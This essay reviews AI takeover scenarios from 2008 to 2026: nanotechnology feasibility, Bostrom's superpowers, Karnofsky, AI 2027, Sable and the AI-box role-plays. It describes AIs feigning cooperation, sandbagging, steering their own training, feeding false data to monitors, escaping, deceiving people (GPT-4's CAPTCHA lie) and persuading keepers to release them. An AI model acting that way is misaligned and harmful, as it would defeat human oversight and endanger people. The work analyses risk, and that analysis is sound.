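|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 27 of 28 | *Mechanosynthesis* |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
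| Extend the other pair | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | Bare silicon | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | Bare silicon | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

In 2003 the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley told Drexler that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to control every atom in a reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. CBN's tools let go more than nine times out of ten on a well-prepared surface, so a designer can overcome stickiness, at least in this case. Allis goes further and writes that the company has resolved the feasibility debate.

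That is too strong, because Drexler's critics doubted the whole machine as well as the single reaction. Multiplying the four success rates for the two carbon chains gives about a 70% chance of completing that eight-atom pattern without a mistake. Drexler's assembler system had up to 150 million atoms, or 75 million placements at two atoms each. For an even chance of getting through *N* placements without an error, the failure rate per placement has to be about

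ln 2 ÷ *N* = 0.69 ÷ 75,000,000 ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁹,

or one in 100 million. CBN's best rate for placing carbon is one failure in about 36. A builder who could find and correct mistakes would not need such perfection, and Blue and colleagues did correct one by removing a stray silicon atom. But the placements were also slow, since the operators took a new image every time they moved the surfaces 50 trillionths of a metre closer. Each tool delivered one pair of atoms and was then spent.

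The carbon work was done in a vacuum at 4 K, on silicon rather than diamond. The redesigned tool also worked at 77 K (about −196 °C). All the experimenters belong to one company that hopes to sell the technology, and *Mechanosynthesis* lists independent replication as still to be done. In a preprint from July 2026, some of the company's scientists did check its identification of the carbon by making similar two-carbon features with a different method, which used electrons to strip hydrogen from acetylene.

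### Stiff machines and living cells

Drexler's *Nanosystems* based the case for assemblers on physics, not on these experiments. It argued that rigid machinery could hold a reactive group by a chemical bond and restrict its movement so tightly that the wanted reaction would nearly always happen instead of unwanted ones.

Stiffness matters because heat makes everything shake. If a tool's mounting has stiffness *k* and the temperature is *T*, the tip strays from its target by a typical distance of

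σ = √(*k*_B*T* ÷ *k*),

where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature *k*_B*T* is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ comes to about 0.2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The 2006 simulations could tolerate an error of 0.5 ångströms in the less forgiving direction, so most placements would land. A mounting a hundred times floppier would stray by about 2 ångströms, which is more than the length of a carbon–carbon bond, and most would miss.

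Living cells get round this problem without stiff parts. Molecules drift until they meet, enzymes favour the right reactions, and the cell repairs or recycles what goes wrong. Cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, but not that a dry, rigid machine could, because no living thing works that way. A commenter called Muireall, replying to titotal, added that a designer who gives up diamond's stiffness ends up with something much like biology and has to design the repair systems as well.

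Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who disputed titotal's conclusions, agreed with titotal that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is very likely possible in some material. Kokotajlo put the chance at about 95%, and titotal at more than 95%. They disagreed about whether a self-copying diamondoid nanofactory is possible, with titotal giving it a 10% chance at most and Kokotajlo perhaps 80%.

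Yudkowsky and titotal have also argued about how far such machines could outdo biology. Yudkowsky compares the forces that hold cell membranes together to static electricity, and contrasts them with the strong covalent bonds throughout diamond. He thinks evolution didn't produce the stronger designs because it works only through small mutations, few of which lead towards rigid, densely bonded structures. titotal replies that this understates biology's strength. A protein's backbone is covalent too, proteins unfolded by heat often refold, and enzymes can do remarkable chemistry because they bend.

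Neither of them denies that diamond is stronger than protein. A diamond machine would survive heat that ruins a protein, and might cut through cells that a bacterium can't enter. But that strength doesn't make the machine any easier to build. Yudkowsky now prefers the term "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made readers worry that nobody knew how to build diamond by mechanosynthesis. The new term covers many more materials, so one of them is more likely to work, but he doesn't explain how to make any of them.

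The change of material doesn't help with the step from proteins to stiff machines either. Proteins work in water, but the Nanofactory Collaboration usually assumes that its tools would need an ultra-high vacuum, because an exposed reactive tip will bond with almost anything it meets. It does not rule out an inert fluid. The machines in Yudkowsky's beaker would therefore have to build a dry workspace or find a way to make rigid materials in water. titotal doubts that a wobbly protein arm would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does. CBN's experiments don't answer this objection, because they use no proteins. They make it harder to call mechanosynthesis impossible, but they used a kind of laboratory that the AI in the story was supposed to do without.

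### Designing without experiments

Yudkowsky's one-week schedule leaves time for one or two orders of protein. The forum writer dankrad argues in *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* that no mind, however clever, could succeed in so few attempts, because the information it needs doesn't exist yet. An experienced engineer can design a new circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have already measured how every chip on it behaves. Nobody has such measurements for the parts of a nanomachine. To get them, an AI would need good laboratories to run precise experiments, build prototypes and report exactly how each one failed.

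An AI might try to replace the experiments with simulation, since physicists know the relevant laws. But storing the exact quantum state of *N* electrons on a grid with *K* points in each direction takes *K*³ᴺ numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them, so even a coarse grid with ten points in each direction would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

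Chemists use approximations instead. The computing time for the most common one, density functional theory, grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms. Drexler's assembler system has about 750,000 times as many atoms as the 200-atom surface in the 2006 simulation, so simulating all of it that way would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as long.

Several people replied to dankrad that an AI wouldn't simulate the whole machine. Chip designers model a single transistor in detail, then treat it as a simple component and combine millions of them. An AI could do the same with molecular parts. It could also invent better approximations, check them against the many measurements already online, and choose designs that still work when the predictions are slightly off. One reply quoted Drexler's observation that engineers built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them. In the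 same passage, however, Drexler says that engineers still learn how strong a type of steel is by pulling a sample until it breaks.

CBN's work shows how well calculation can predict the behaviour of one small part. Cowie and colleagues estimated the strength of the two bonds that compete when the tool pulls away: 5.20 eV for the carbon's bond to the tool and 5.14 eV for its bond to the chip. If anything, these figures suggest that the carbon should stay on the tool, but in the laboratory it transferred to the chip 93% of the time. A fuller simulation of the whole movement did reproduce the transfer. However, the team learned how often the tool works, and how much that depends on the surface, by trying it hundreds of times.

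The argument against a single attempt is strong for completely new kinds of machines, given existing measurements. It would weaken as people published more measurements, and dankrad expects to have to reconsider it if automated factories, general-purpose robots or nanotechnology research advance far enough.

### AlphaFold as a test of the old scenario

Yudkowsky's main reply to dankrad was that critics had used the same reasoning to doubt him about protein folding, and had been wrong. He had considered folding the hardest step in his scenario, and had claimed only that a superintelligence could handle proteins specially chosen to fold predictably. AlphaFold 2 was far from a superintelligence, yet it could predict the structures of natural proteins, which is a harder problem.

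He was right about this, and the critics' mistake is a reason to distrust confident claims that some part of molecular science can't be calculated. Researchers can now also use computers to design new proteins, as well as to predict the structures of existing ones. David Baker was recognized for this design work in 2024, when he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's developers.

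But AlphaFold relied on experiments, because it learned from a public database of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring one at a time. Yudkowsky himself describes its method as brute statistical force applied to patterns in such a database. No comparable database exists for molecular machines that build things, because the only ones that exist are found in nature. Another commenter pointed out that AlphaFold 2 gave low-confidence predictions for some regions of proteins, such as long loops, and did not solve how proteins behave when they interact. The machine in the beaker would consist of many interacting proteins, and small errors in each would add up.

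### How many attempts, and how long

An AI could also make many attempts at once. Suppose that getting from proteins to an assembler takes six stages, and that one design in ten works at each stage. If the AI had to commit to all six without feedback, each complete plan would have a one-in-a-million chance of working, and it would need about three million plans for a 95% chance of success. If somebody reported the results after each stage, it would need 46 designs per stage, or 276 altogether, for the same chance.

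These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how parallel trials can greatly reduce the number of rounds, as long as the AI learns what happened in each one. Someone skilled with laboratory instruments would have to collect those results several times, and the earlier scenario included only a stranger mixing vials. One reply to dankrad suggested building the experiments into the machines themselves, so that they would test variations without outside help, but an AI could do that only once it had a first working machine.

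The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long an AI would need to develop nanotechnology, and few people have tried to calculate this. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that writers have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but very little about how long those AIs would need to develop a particular technology. Epoch AI knew of only one public analysis that estimated such a time, and it was about solar power. Neither titotal's estimate of 60 years nor the guesses on the other side come from such a calculation.

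Kokotajlo thinks titotal's figure addresses the wrong question, because titotal assumes that human scientists do the research. He asks instead what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. His wild guess is a 50% chance of some extremely powerful nanofactory, with only about a 5% chance that it would be diamondoid. He imagines a whole nation of obedient people doing physical work for the AIs, with no assumption of secrecy, and thinks they could build an automated laboratory in a year or two.

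titotal expects experiments to hold the AIs back even then. If they rely on people in laboratories, the work goes at a human pace, and if they want to replace those people, they first need people to build the robots. titotal also expects that someone in the obedient nation would warn the rest of the world. If the AIs had such complete control over people that nobody did, titotal asks, why would they need nanotechnology?

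## How the scenarios changed between 2008 and 2026

titotal asked why an AI with complete control over people would still need nanotechnology. Most of the well-known scenarios written since 2008 start from a similar thought. Yudkowsky's AI had the help of one stranger with a beaker. The AIs in later stories have employees, allies and sometimes whole governments working for them, and they get this help through persuasion, hacking or money.

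The table below sorts seven scenarios by the five links that a takeover story has to supply. The first is from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, and the second is from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading-group guide from the same year, summarises the book's chapter on takeover. Three scenarios date from 2022: Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay and two short sketches by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, one about AI assistants and one about weapons. *AI 2027*, a near-future story with specific dates by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, came out in April 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares published the story of Sable in September 2025.

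| Scenario | Freedom from its owners | Resources | Hands | Defeating opposition | Self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2008) | Assumed, with an internet connection | Enough to pay a laboratory | Laboratory staff and one helper, then molecular machines | Molecular machines | Molecular machines |
| Bostrom (2014) | Feigned cooperation, manipulation, hacking | Earned and stolen money, stolen hardware | People it manipulates, then new technology | New weapons | New technology, with little detail |
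| Karnofsky (2022) | Allies who rent servers, or faked work on a company's machines | Trading, research, ever more copies | Human allies, robots with hidden back doors | Weapons, hacked equipment, sheer numbers | Its own factories and robots |
| Ngo and colleagues (2022), assistants | Users hand over decisions | The companies it comes to run | Those companies' staff | Manipulation and biased information | Not covered |
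| Ngo and colleagues (2022), weapons | Not covered | Not covered | Weapons factories it hacks or talks its way into | New weapons, used for attack or extortion | Not covered |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Its developer keeps using it despite warning signs | The developer's data centres, government backing | Human workers, then robots | Persuasion, a sham treaty, engineered disease | A robot economy |
| Sable (2025) | Escapes from its developer | Stolen money, rented chips | People it recruits, then robots | An engineered virus | Robots, then molecular machines |

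The table lists influential scenarios picked by hand, partly because their steps are clear enough to sort. Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of takeover scenarios by mechanism. The table can show that a mechanism had appeared by a certain date, but not how common it was.

In the 2008 row, molecular machines carry out most of the steps in the last three columns. The newer scenarios use hacking, money and persuasion mainly in the first two columns, which Yudkowsky had left almost empty, and also to get people to do physical work in the third. In the last two columns, engineered diseases, drones and robots replace the molecular machines. The newer scenarios therefore have a much longer beginning and more ordinary machinery at the end.

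### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's 2014 list already contained all three digital routes: persuasion, hacking and money. He named six "superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8* gives them with their uses:

- intelligence amplification, for improving its own mind;
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opponents;
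- social manipulation, for escaping control and winning support;
- hacking, for escaping control and for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure;
- technology research, for creating weapons, surveillance and space transport;
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the takeover.

Bostrom said an AI has a "superpower" at a kind of task only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation at that kind of task. A program that could out-hack any single person would not have a hacking superpower if the world's security teams, working together, could still keep it out.

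Bostrom also expected AIs to differ in their capability profiles, meaning the pattern of what each does well and badly. An AI might, for example, be strong at code and weak at handling objects. Bostrom's AI doesn't need all six superpowers at the start, because it can use some skills to develop others. An AI that is very good at AI research could use that skill to improve its own social skills.

The takeover has four phases. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that increasingly helps to improve itself. The AI then takes over most of that work and becomes far more intelligent, perhaps gaining any superpowers it lacked. Next, it secretly makes a long-term plan while pretending to be nice, and escapes human control if it has to. Finally, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the start so that nobody can resist.

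In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated persuasion and hacking mostly as ways to prepare for a takeover, and still favoured nanotechnology for carrying it out. He imagined self-copying devices that spread round the world in numbers too small to detect and then, at a set time, multiply into nerve-gas factories or mosquito-like robots. He added that an AI might instead hijack politics, manipulate financial markets or take over existing weapons, but he thought these methods could be needlessly slow for an AI able to build its own infrastructure at molecular speed.

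*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that greater intelligence would bring greater power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their enormous advantage over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had produced no such advantage. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse.

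The comparison is a good warning against assuming that a bigger brain automatically brings power. It works less well against the digital routes, because an elephant gets nothing from what mice have built, while an AI connected to the internet could use human banks, computer networks and laboratories, and ask people for help in their own languages.

### A materials scientist objects

In 2013, a year before Bostrom's book, someone with a background in materials science posted *For FAI* on LessWrong, a forum where Yudkowsky had published much of his writing. FAI stands for "friendly AI", then a common name for superintelligent AI that would be safe for people. The post asked supporters of work on friendly AI to stop relying on molecular nanotechnology when they explained the danger of AI.

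Part of the complaint was about physics, on much the same grounds as titotal's and dankrad's later objections. The writer compared building nanomachines from a few bottles of chemicals to building specific Lego structures by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded.

The writer's other concerns were about credibility. Readers who know some physics become suspicious when an explanation skips the hard part, and the writer was nervous about showing such material to colleagues. Someone who first heard the argument as "smart computer, therefore nanobots" might permanently dismiss the whole subject as science fiction. The writer found this especially frustrating because the nanobots seemed unnecessary. A smarter-than-human AI could take control by "less magical means", such as manipulating people, rigging elections, making friends and killing its enemies.

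*For FAI* also pointed out that a detail can make a story more vivid while making it less likely. Let P(A) be the chance that someone builds a superhuman AI, and P(N | A) the chance that such an AI develops nanotechnology. The chance of both is

P(A) × P(N | A),

which can't be greater than P(A). If the first figure were 50% and the second 10%, the full story would have a 5% chance of coming true, however convincing it sounded.

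One reader answered that nanotechnology was only an example. The reader argued that an AI might invent or find a new use for any of a dozen technologies, so the chance that at least one would work was high. This reader defended the conclusion but in effect conceded the point about presentation, since a newcomer who hears only the nanotechnology version doesn't know about the other eleven. Another reader agreed that an AI could use conventional methods, just as it could paint the Moon yellow, but thought it unlikely to do either. This is close to Yudkowsky's lower-bound argument that an AI would use conventional methods only if it had nothing better.

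The two sides were partly answering different questions. The second reader was predicting what a superintelligence would do, while the post was about how little one has to assume to show that it would be dangerous. Later scenario writers mostly addressed the post's question.

### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of workers

Karnofsky began his 2022 essay by restating Bostrom's list, which he expected many readers to find convincing enough. He then offered those who didn't another argument, in which the AIs are no smarter than people but there are a great many of them.

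His figure of several hundred million copies comes from the gap between what it costs to train an AI and what it costs to run one. Training is the long computation that produces the system in the first place. Karnofsky assumed that it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train the first human-level AI, and that one copy would then need about 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computers used for training could therefore supply

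10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of running time, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies working for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and more than 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves.

The result depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. If each needed 100 times as much, the same machines would support about three million copies, which is more workers than any company employs but far fewer than the human workforce. Karnofsky treats his figure as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and could find ways to run on fewer of them.

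He compares the situation to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks their inability to touch anything on Earth would not make anyone feel safe. The attackers could still pay people, control robots remotely, trade on markets and look for holes in computer security.

In his main version, people spread AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable. The AIs behave well most of the time and wait for a real chance of winning, like a discontented population that avoids hopeless uprisings. Meanwhile, they try to get property where nobody can shut them down. They might persuade or threaten political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AIs, or help manufacture robots with back doors that let them take control later.

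A second version is set in a more cautious world, where people use only a small part of the available computing power for advanced AI. Karnofsky thinks this could be more dangerous in some ways, because a single escaped AI would have a lot of unused capacity to expand into and little competition. It could break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, then find human allies to rent more servers. To outsiders, this might look like investors renting computers for a trading business.

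An obvious objection is that rival companies and governments would each have their own AIs, so none could overpower all the others. Karnofsky answers, correctly, that this balance is no help if the AIs side with one another against people. He shows that a united population of AIs would be formidable, but he assumes that AIs built by competing organisations would unite and leaves the reasons to other essays.

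Neither version involves molecular machines. His AIs win with engineered diseases, large numbers of military robots or control of other people's equipment. Nanotechnology appears only in a footnote, which refers readers to a passage about it on the blog Wait But Why.

### From one AI to many assistants

Ngo and colleagues sketch one scenario of the newer kind and one of the older kind. In the newer kind, people use AIs as personal assistants. The assistants manipulate their users' emotions and give them slanted information, and people give them responsibility for more and more important work, including the design of better AIs. Eventually the assistants are effectively running large corporations. In the older kind, AIs design weapons more powerful than any that people control, get into the factories needed to make them, and use the weapons to attack or extort.

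Ngo and colleagues say that the weapons sketch is the closer of the two to Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, because a few AIs quickly invent something that overwhelms everyone else. But the first half of their sketch is digital, with the AIs gaining access to factories by hacking or persuasion, whereas Yudkowsky's AI planned to do without factories.

Ngo and colleagues attach a piece of real evidence to each scenario. Many users of the chatbot Replika had formed romantic attachments to it, and researchers had turned a drug-discovery AI to designing toxins. Both examples fall far short of the scenarios' outcomes, since loving a chatbot doesn't mean giving it a company to run, and someone still has to make a toxin after a computer has designed it. But they show a change in method, because Ngo and colleagues wanted to connect the danger to systems that already existed. They complain that most earlier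 writing on the subject used abstract concepts with no grounding in modern machine learning.

They argue that intelligent agents tend to be good at getting what they want, so releasing AIs that seek power would be an unacceptable risk even if nobody could say how the AIs would get it. Their case therefore doesn't depend on either sketch.

By 2023, some scenarios required no important new inventions. In one of them, an AI company relies on an adviser system it doesn't understand, and the adviser secretly breaks into rival laboratories and installs copies of itself in their best AIs. Competition between countries then pushes everyone to let these systems automate factories and armies. The AIs feed false information to the people monitoring them, much as the Stuxnet computer worm showed false readings to technicians at an Iranian nuclear plant. The AIs attack last, with drones or a virus, which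 is easier than first making sure the economy can run without people. The scenario doesn't require fast progress and could take 20 years.

### *AI 2027*

The AI in *AI 2027* hardly needs to escape. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AIs to speed up its own research and finds evidence that one of them, Agent-4, is working against its instructions. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and brings its systems back under control. In the other, it carries on because it fears losing its lead to China, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company.

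The successor gains power mainly by being useful and persuasive. It advises officials, wins over doubters and gets permission to direct a fast-growing robot industry, which human workers help it build. The American and Chinese AIs then arrange a peace treaty that satisfies both governments, while secretly dividing the future between themselves. In 2030, when robots can do the necessary work, the AIs release diseases that spread quietly and become deadly when a chemical spray triggers them. Drones hunt down most of the survivors.

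Kokotajlo's defence of nanofactories against titotal shows that he still took advanced molecular technology seriously, but *AI 2027* doesn't depend on it. By the time the AIs kill anyone, people have already given them factories, robots and the authority to use both. This makes the final attack easier to believe, but the scenario's plausibility now depends on the middle of the story, where two suspicious governments must keep handing over control.

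### Sable and the same author 17 years earlier

Yudkowsky wrote the 2008 scenario alone and the Sable story with Soares. Comparing them shows how one writer's scenarios changed, although some of the differences may come from Soares.

Sable's first opponent is the company that made it. Galvanic sets it to work on a large collection of mathematical problems, running on 200,000 chips for 16 hours. Sable does most of its thinking in vectors, which are long lists of numbers, instead of English. At 100 vectors a second on each chip, it produces

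100 × 200,000 × 57,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹²

vectors in that time. The passages that AI in Context quotes from the book equate a trillion of them to 14,000 years of human thought, if each is worth one English word.

Sable knows that Galvanic will use its answers to train it further, so it solves a few of the problems while repeating the thoughts it wants its future versions to have. Training will then strengthen those thoughts along with the mathematics. Sable could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that was unsolved when the book came out, but it holds back to avoid attention. Galvanic has safeguards against escape, but the one that should raise an alarm fails because Sable's way of thinking has changed into something it can't recognise.

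Once copies of Sable are running outside Galvanic, they need chips, money and people, which they get through theft, paid work, and deceiving or pressuring people online. They also break back into Galvanic. The company plans to release a smaller version of its model, as AI companies often do, and the copies replace it with one of their own. Sable also builds versions of itself that are brilliant in one field but too limited to disobey. One specialises in biomedicine.

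Biology first appears at this point, with the cancer-causing virus that makes people depend on Sable for cures. Molecular machines appear only after Sable has become superintelligent, whereas in the 2008 scenario they appear in the first week.

Yudkowsky didn't abandon nanotechnology. He and Soares began with a weaker AI, Sable, which can't design molecular machines right away. It needs time, money, equipment and helpers to become as capable as the AI that the 2008 chapter assumed from the start. Sable does most of its hacking and persuasion before it reaches that level.

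The video version by AI in Context keeps the basic plot but goes further in the same direction. In the video, Sable thinks in words, runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind, and retrains itself directly instead of trying to steer its owner's training.

### What the public heard in September 2026

The argument reached a much larger audience on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) quotes his warning that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". Coxon estimated a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. News organisations then had to explain how that could happen.

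Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described an AI that evades oversight, copies itself and resists being shut down. Such an AI might develop biological or chemical weapons for people who wanted them, cripple infrastructure with a huge cyberattack, or centralise power until civilisation collapsed. It might also help build more capable versions of itself before anyone understood what was happening.

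Israel Hayom (2026) described an AI that manipulates two nuclear-armed countries into war, and one that secretly spreads a biological weapon and then triggers it with a chemical spray, as in *AI 2027*. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, Associated Press, 2026) listed weapons, a lethal pathogen, the manipulation of governments into conflict, and the disruption of food, energy and communications. It also reported a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year if companies didn't spend more time on safeguards.

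Neither Axios nor Veiga mentions nanotechnology. The paper-clip thought experiment, which Israel Hayom retold, may still involve something like it. In it, a superintelligent machine ordered to make as many paper clips as possible turns all the matter on Earth, including people, into paper clips. This would require very advanced physical technology, but the thought experiment is about the AI's goal, so nobody has to explain the technology.

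A second Associated Press article, which ABC News published as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), looked more closely at nuclear war and disease. It cited a RAND report that found AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. That could change if armed forces used AI in launch decisions, or if an AI got into those systems without permission. On disease, RAND described attackers making new pathogens in a laboratory and releasing them in several places, with people in charge throughout.

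That last detail matters because press accounts often confuse destructive attacks involving AI with an AI takeover. Terrorists who used an AI to design a virus could kill a great many people without any AI gaining power. Their attack would accomplish only one step in a takeover scenario, the defeat of human opposition. The same is true of a cyberattack on the electricity supply. An AI that carried one out would also have to keep its own computers running, which neither Axios nor Veiga discusses.

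The mechanism a scenario assumes also affects which precautions seem sensible. Klare describes the Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives that would require the largest AI companies to build a way to disable their systems quickly. A kill switch might help against an AI still running on its developer's computers, but it would do much less against Yudkowsky's molecular machines, or against an AI like Sable after its copies had moved elsewhere.

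Leaving out nanotechnology didn't satisfy the sceptics. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that the arguments were science fiction and that AI companies found them useful for recruiting. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that AI was already doing harm and that some of what Coxon said was true, but thought that constant attention to "end-of-the-world fantasies" had made matters worse. According to ABC News, Coxon admitted that he needed to get better at explaining how AI would end humanity and that specific scenarios were very hard to convey.

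### Did writers follow the machines?

The simplest explanation for the change is that AI became good at language and code before it was good at molecular engineering, and writers adjusted their scenarios to match. If so, persuasion and hacking should have become prominent only after language models had shown some skill at them.

The dates don't fit well with the idea that language models caused this change. *For FAI* recommended manipulation and rigged elections in 2013, and Bostrom listed hacking, social manipulation and moneymaking in 2014, when no language model could hold a sensible conversation. Even Karnofsky's essay came out some months before ChatGPT. He says little about language models and reasons from what any human-level worker could do through a computer.

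Language models did change how much detail a writer could give. In 2008, Yudkowsky had to ask his readers to imagine an AI that fools a helper. Ngo and colleagues, in a later revision of their paper, could cite an early version of GPT-4 that needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out of websites. It reasoned that it shouldn't reveal it was a robot, then told a person that it had a visual impairment. By 2025, AI in Context could base a retelling on larger versions of technology that its viewers already used. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributed the new seriousness of the debate partly to a year of great leaps in autonomy and hacking ability.

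AI also improved at things other than language. AlphaFold 2 made the first step of Yudkowsky's protein story look more realistic, and he said so when he retold it in 2022. A writer guided only by AI's progress might have kept the proteins and dropped the diamondoid. To some extent this happened. Engineered diseases, which need biological skill but no new kind of machine, appear in Karnofsky's essay, *AI 2027*, the Sable story and nearly every press account.

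### The wish to be believed

There is more direct evidence that writers wanted to persuade people who had laughed at the older story, because some of them said so. Persuading those people was the whole purpose of *For FAI*. Karnofsky wrote that many people found the idea of AI going to war with humans comical, and that he would try to make it feel "more serious and real". AI in Context said it changed Sable mainly to make it more similar to current AI systems and to fit the story into a 40-minute video.

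These writers may have believed the new stories at least as much as the old ones. A writer who thinks an AI could win in several ways can reasonably begin with the one that readers will find easiest to accept. Karnofsky didn't dispute the argument from superintelligence, but he thought the danger didn't depend on it.

Scenarios that assume a less capable AI are easier to believe at the start but need more explanation later. A superintelligence with self-copying molecular machines wins almost by definition, while an AI with human-level skills might lose because it trusts the wrong ally, runs out of money or gets caught. Explaining how it avoids these failures adds steps that a sceptic can dispute.

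Yudkowsky also wanted to be believed, but he still used diamondoid bacteria in *AGI Ruin*, nine years after *For FAI* had asked people on his own forum to stop using such examples. He preferred to defend the claim about what a superintelligence could do, even if many readers found the example absurd. The wish to persuade sceptics explains Karnofsky's essay and the Sable video much better than it explains Yudkowsky's writing before 2025.

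### Slower progress and more AIs

Some writers changed the scenario because they expected humans to lose control more gradually. In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined one AI quickly pulling far ahead of everyone else. In 2019, when even the best language models struggled to write a coherent page, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a more gradual loss of control in his essay *What Failure Looks Like*. According to Ngo and colleagues, many researchers worry more about this gradual loss than about sudden new weapons, and expect it to involve millions or billions of AI copies working throughout society.

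Expecting slow progress leads naturally to scenarios of persuasion and cyberattack. If progress is slow, AIs will spend years working in banks, offices and armies before any of them could invent a nanofactory, and they will have colleagues to persuade and accounts to manage. Karnofsky cites Christiano's work for his own picture of a world full of AIs waiting for an opportunity, so the influence is clear in his case.

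This explanation doesn't account for the scenarios of 2025. *AI 2027* has many copies of its AIs, but they go from being useful research assistants to controlling the world in a few years. Sable begins as a single mind that escapes soon after its training, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's original picture than to Christiano's. Both stories still rely on hacking or persuasion.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described Christiano as a longstanding believer in relatively gradual progress, but reported that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The two views are compatible, since a gradual process can be close to its end. If expectations of slow progress had been the main reason for leaving out nanotechnology, shorter forecasts might have brought it back. Amodei's forecast in September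 2026 was one of the shortest, but he was worried about agents taking over the internet.

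## Persuasion as a route to power

Nearly every well-known scenario since 2014 has an AI persuading somebody, but writers use "persuasion" to mean several different things. TakeoverBench, a website about takeover stories and the abilities they require, covers the whole route in one sentence about communication, social engineering and long-term planning on its page *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*. The scenarios describe four kinds of persuasion. An AI might change the opinions of millions of people, win over one key person, trick or blackmail someone into doing a task, or become an adviser that leaders rely on.

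Changing public opinion would mainly help an AI defeat opposition, since voters and officials who like it are less likely to restrict it. Winning over one well-placed person could help it escape its developers' control, because an engineer with the right access can switch off a monitor or copy the system to an outside server. An AI could also use deception or blackmail to get people to do physical work for it, like the stranger who mixes the vials in Yudkowsky's protein story. An AI that serves as an adviser could make progress on each of the first four links, as the one in *AI 2027* does. Bostrom grouped most of these methods under a single superpower, social manipulation.

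None of the four supplies self-sufficiency, because each of them works through people.

### The AI-box role-plays

People who hear that an advanced AI might be dangerous often suggest keeping it on a sealed computer and only talking to it. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence would persuade its keeper to let it out. People usually replied that the keeper could just say no.

In 2002 Yudkowsky used a role-play to test whether an AI could persuade a person to release it. He played the AI, and someone who felt sure they would refuse played the gatekeeper. They talked in a private online chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could resolve in advance never to give in, and Yudkowsky would pay $10 if he failed to get out. His July 2002 announcement, *AI-Box Experiments*, listed two games, one against Nathan Russell in March and one for $20 against David McFadzean in July, and both men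 let him out.

Yudkowsky published the names, the results and a suggested set of rules, but no transcripts. In a mailing-list message that July, he explained that he didn't want readers to read the conversation and decide they "wouldn't have been convinced by that". If they didn't know what had happened, they would find it harder to argue that it couldn't happen to them.

The secrecy also means that nobody else can tell what worked. The gatekeepers may have given in partly because they wanted other people to take the danger seriously, and because releasing a pretend AI does no harm. Yudkowsky later reported three more games for much larger stakes. He won the first and lost the other two. Three wins in five games against volunteers is weak evidence of how often a real guard would give in. The games are better evidence that people who feel certain they would refuse can be wrong.

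A real AI would have advantages that Yudkowsky lacked. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one, never gets tired, and can talk for as long as the other person is willing. Someone guarding an AI for a year would also have to resist persuasion for far longer than the two hours in Yudkowsky's experiments.

### What the experiments measured

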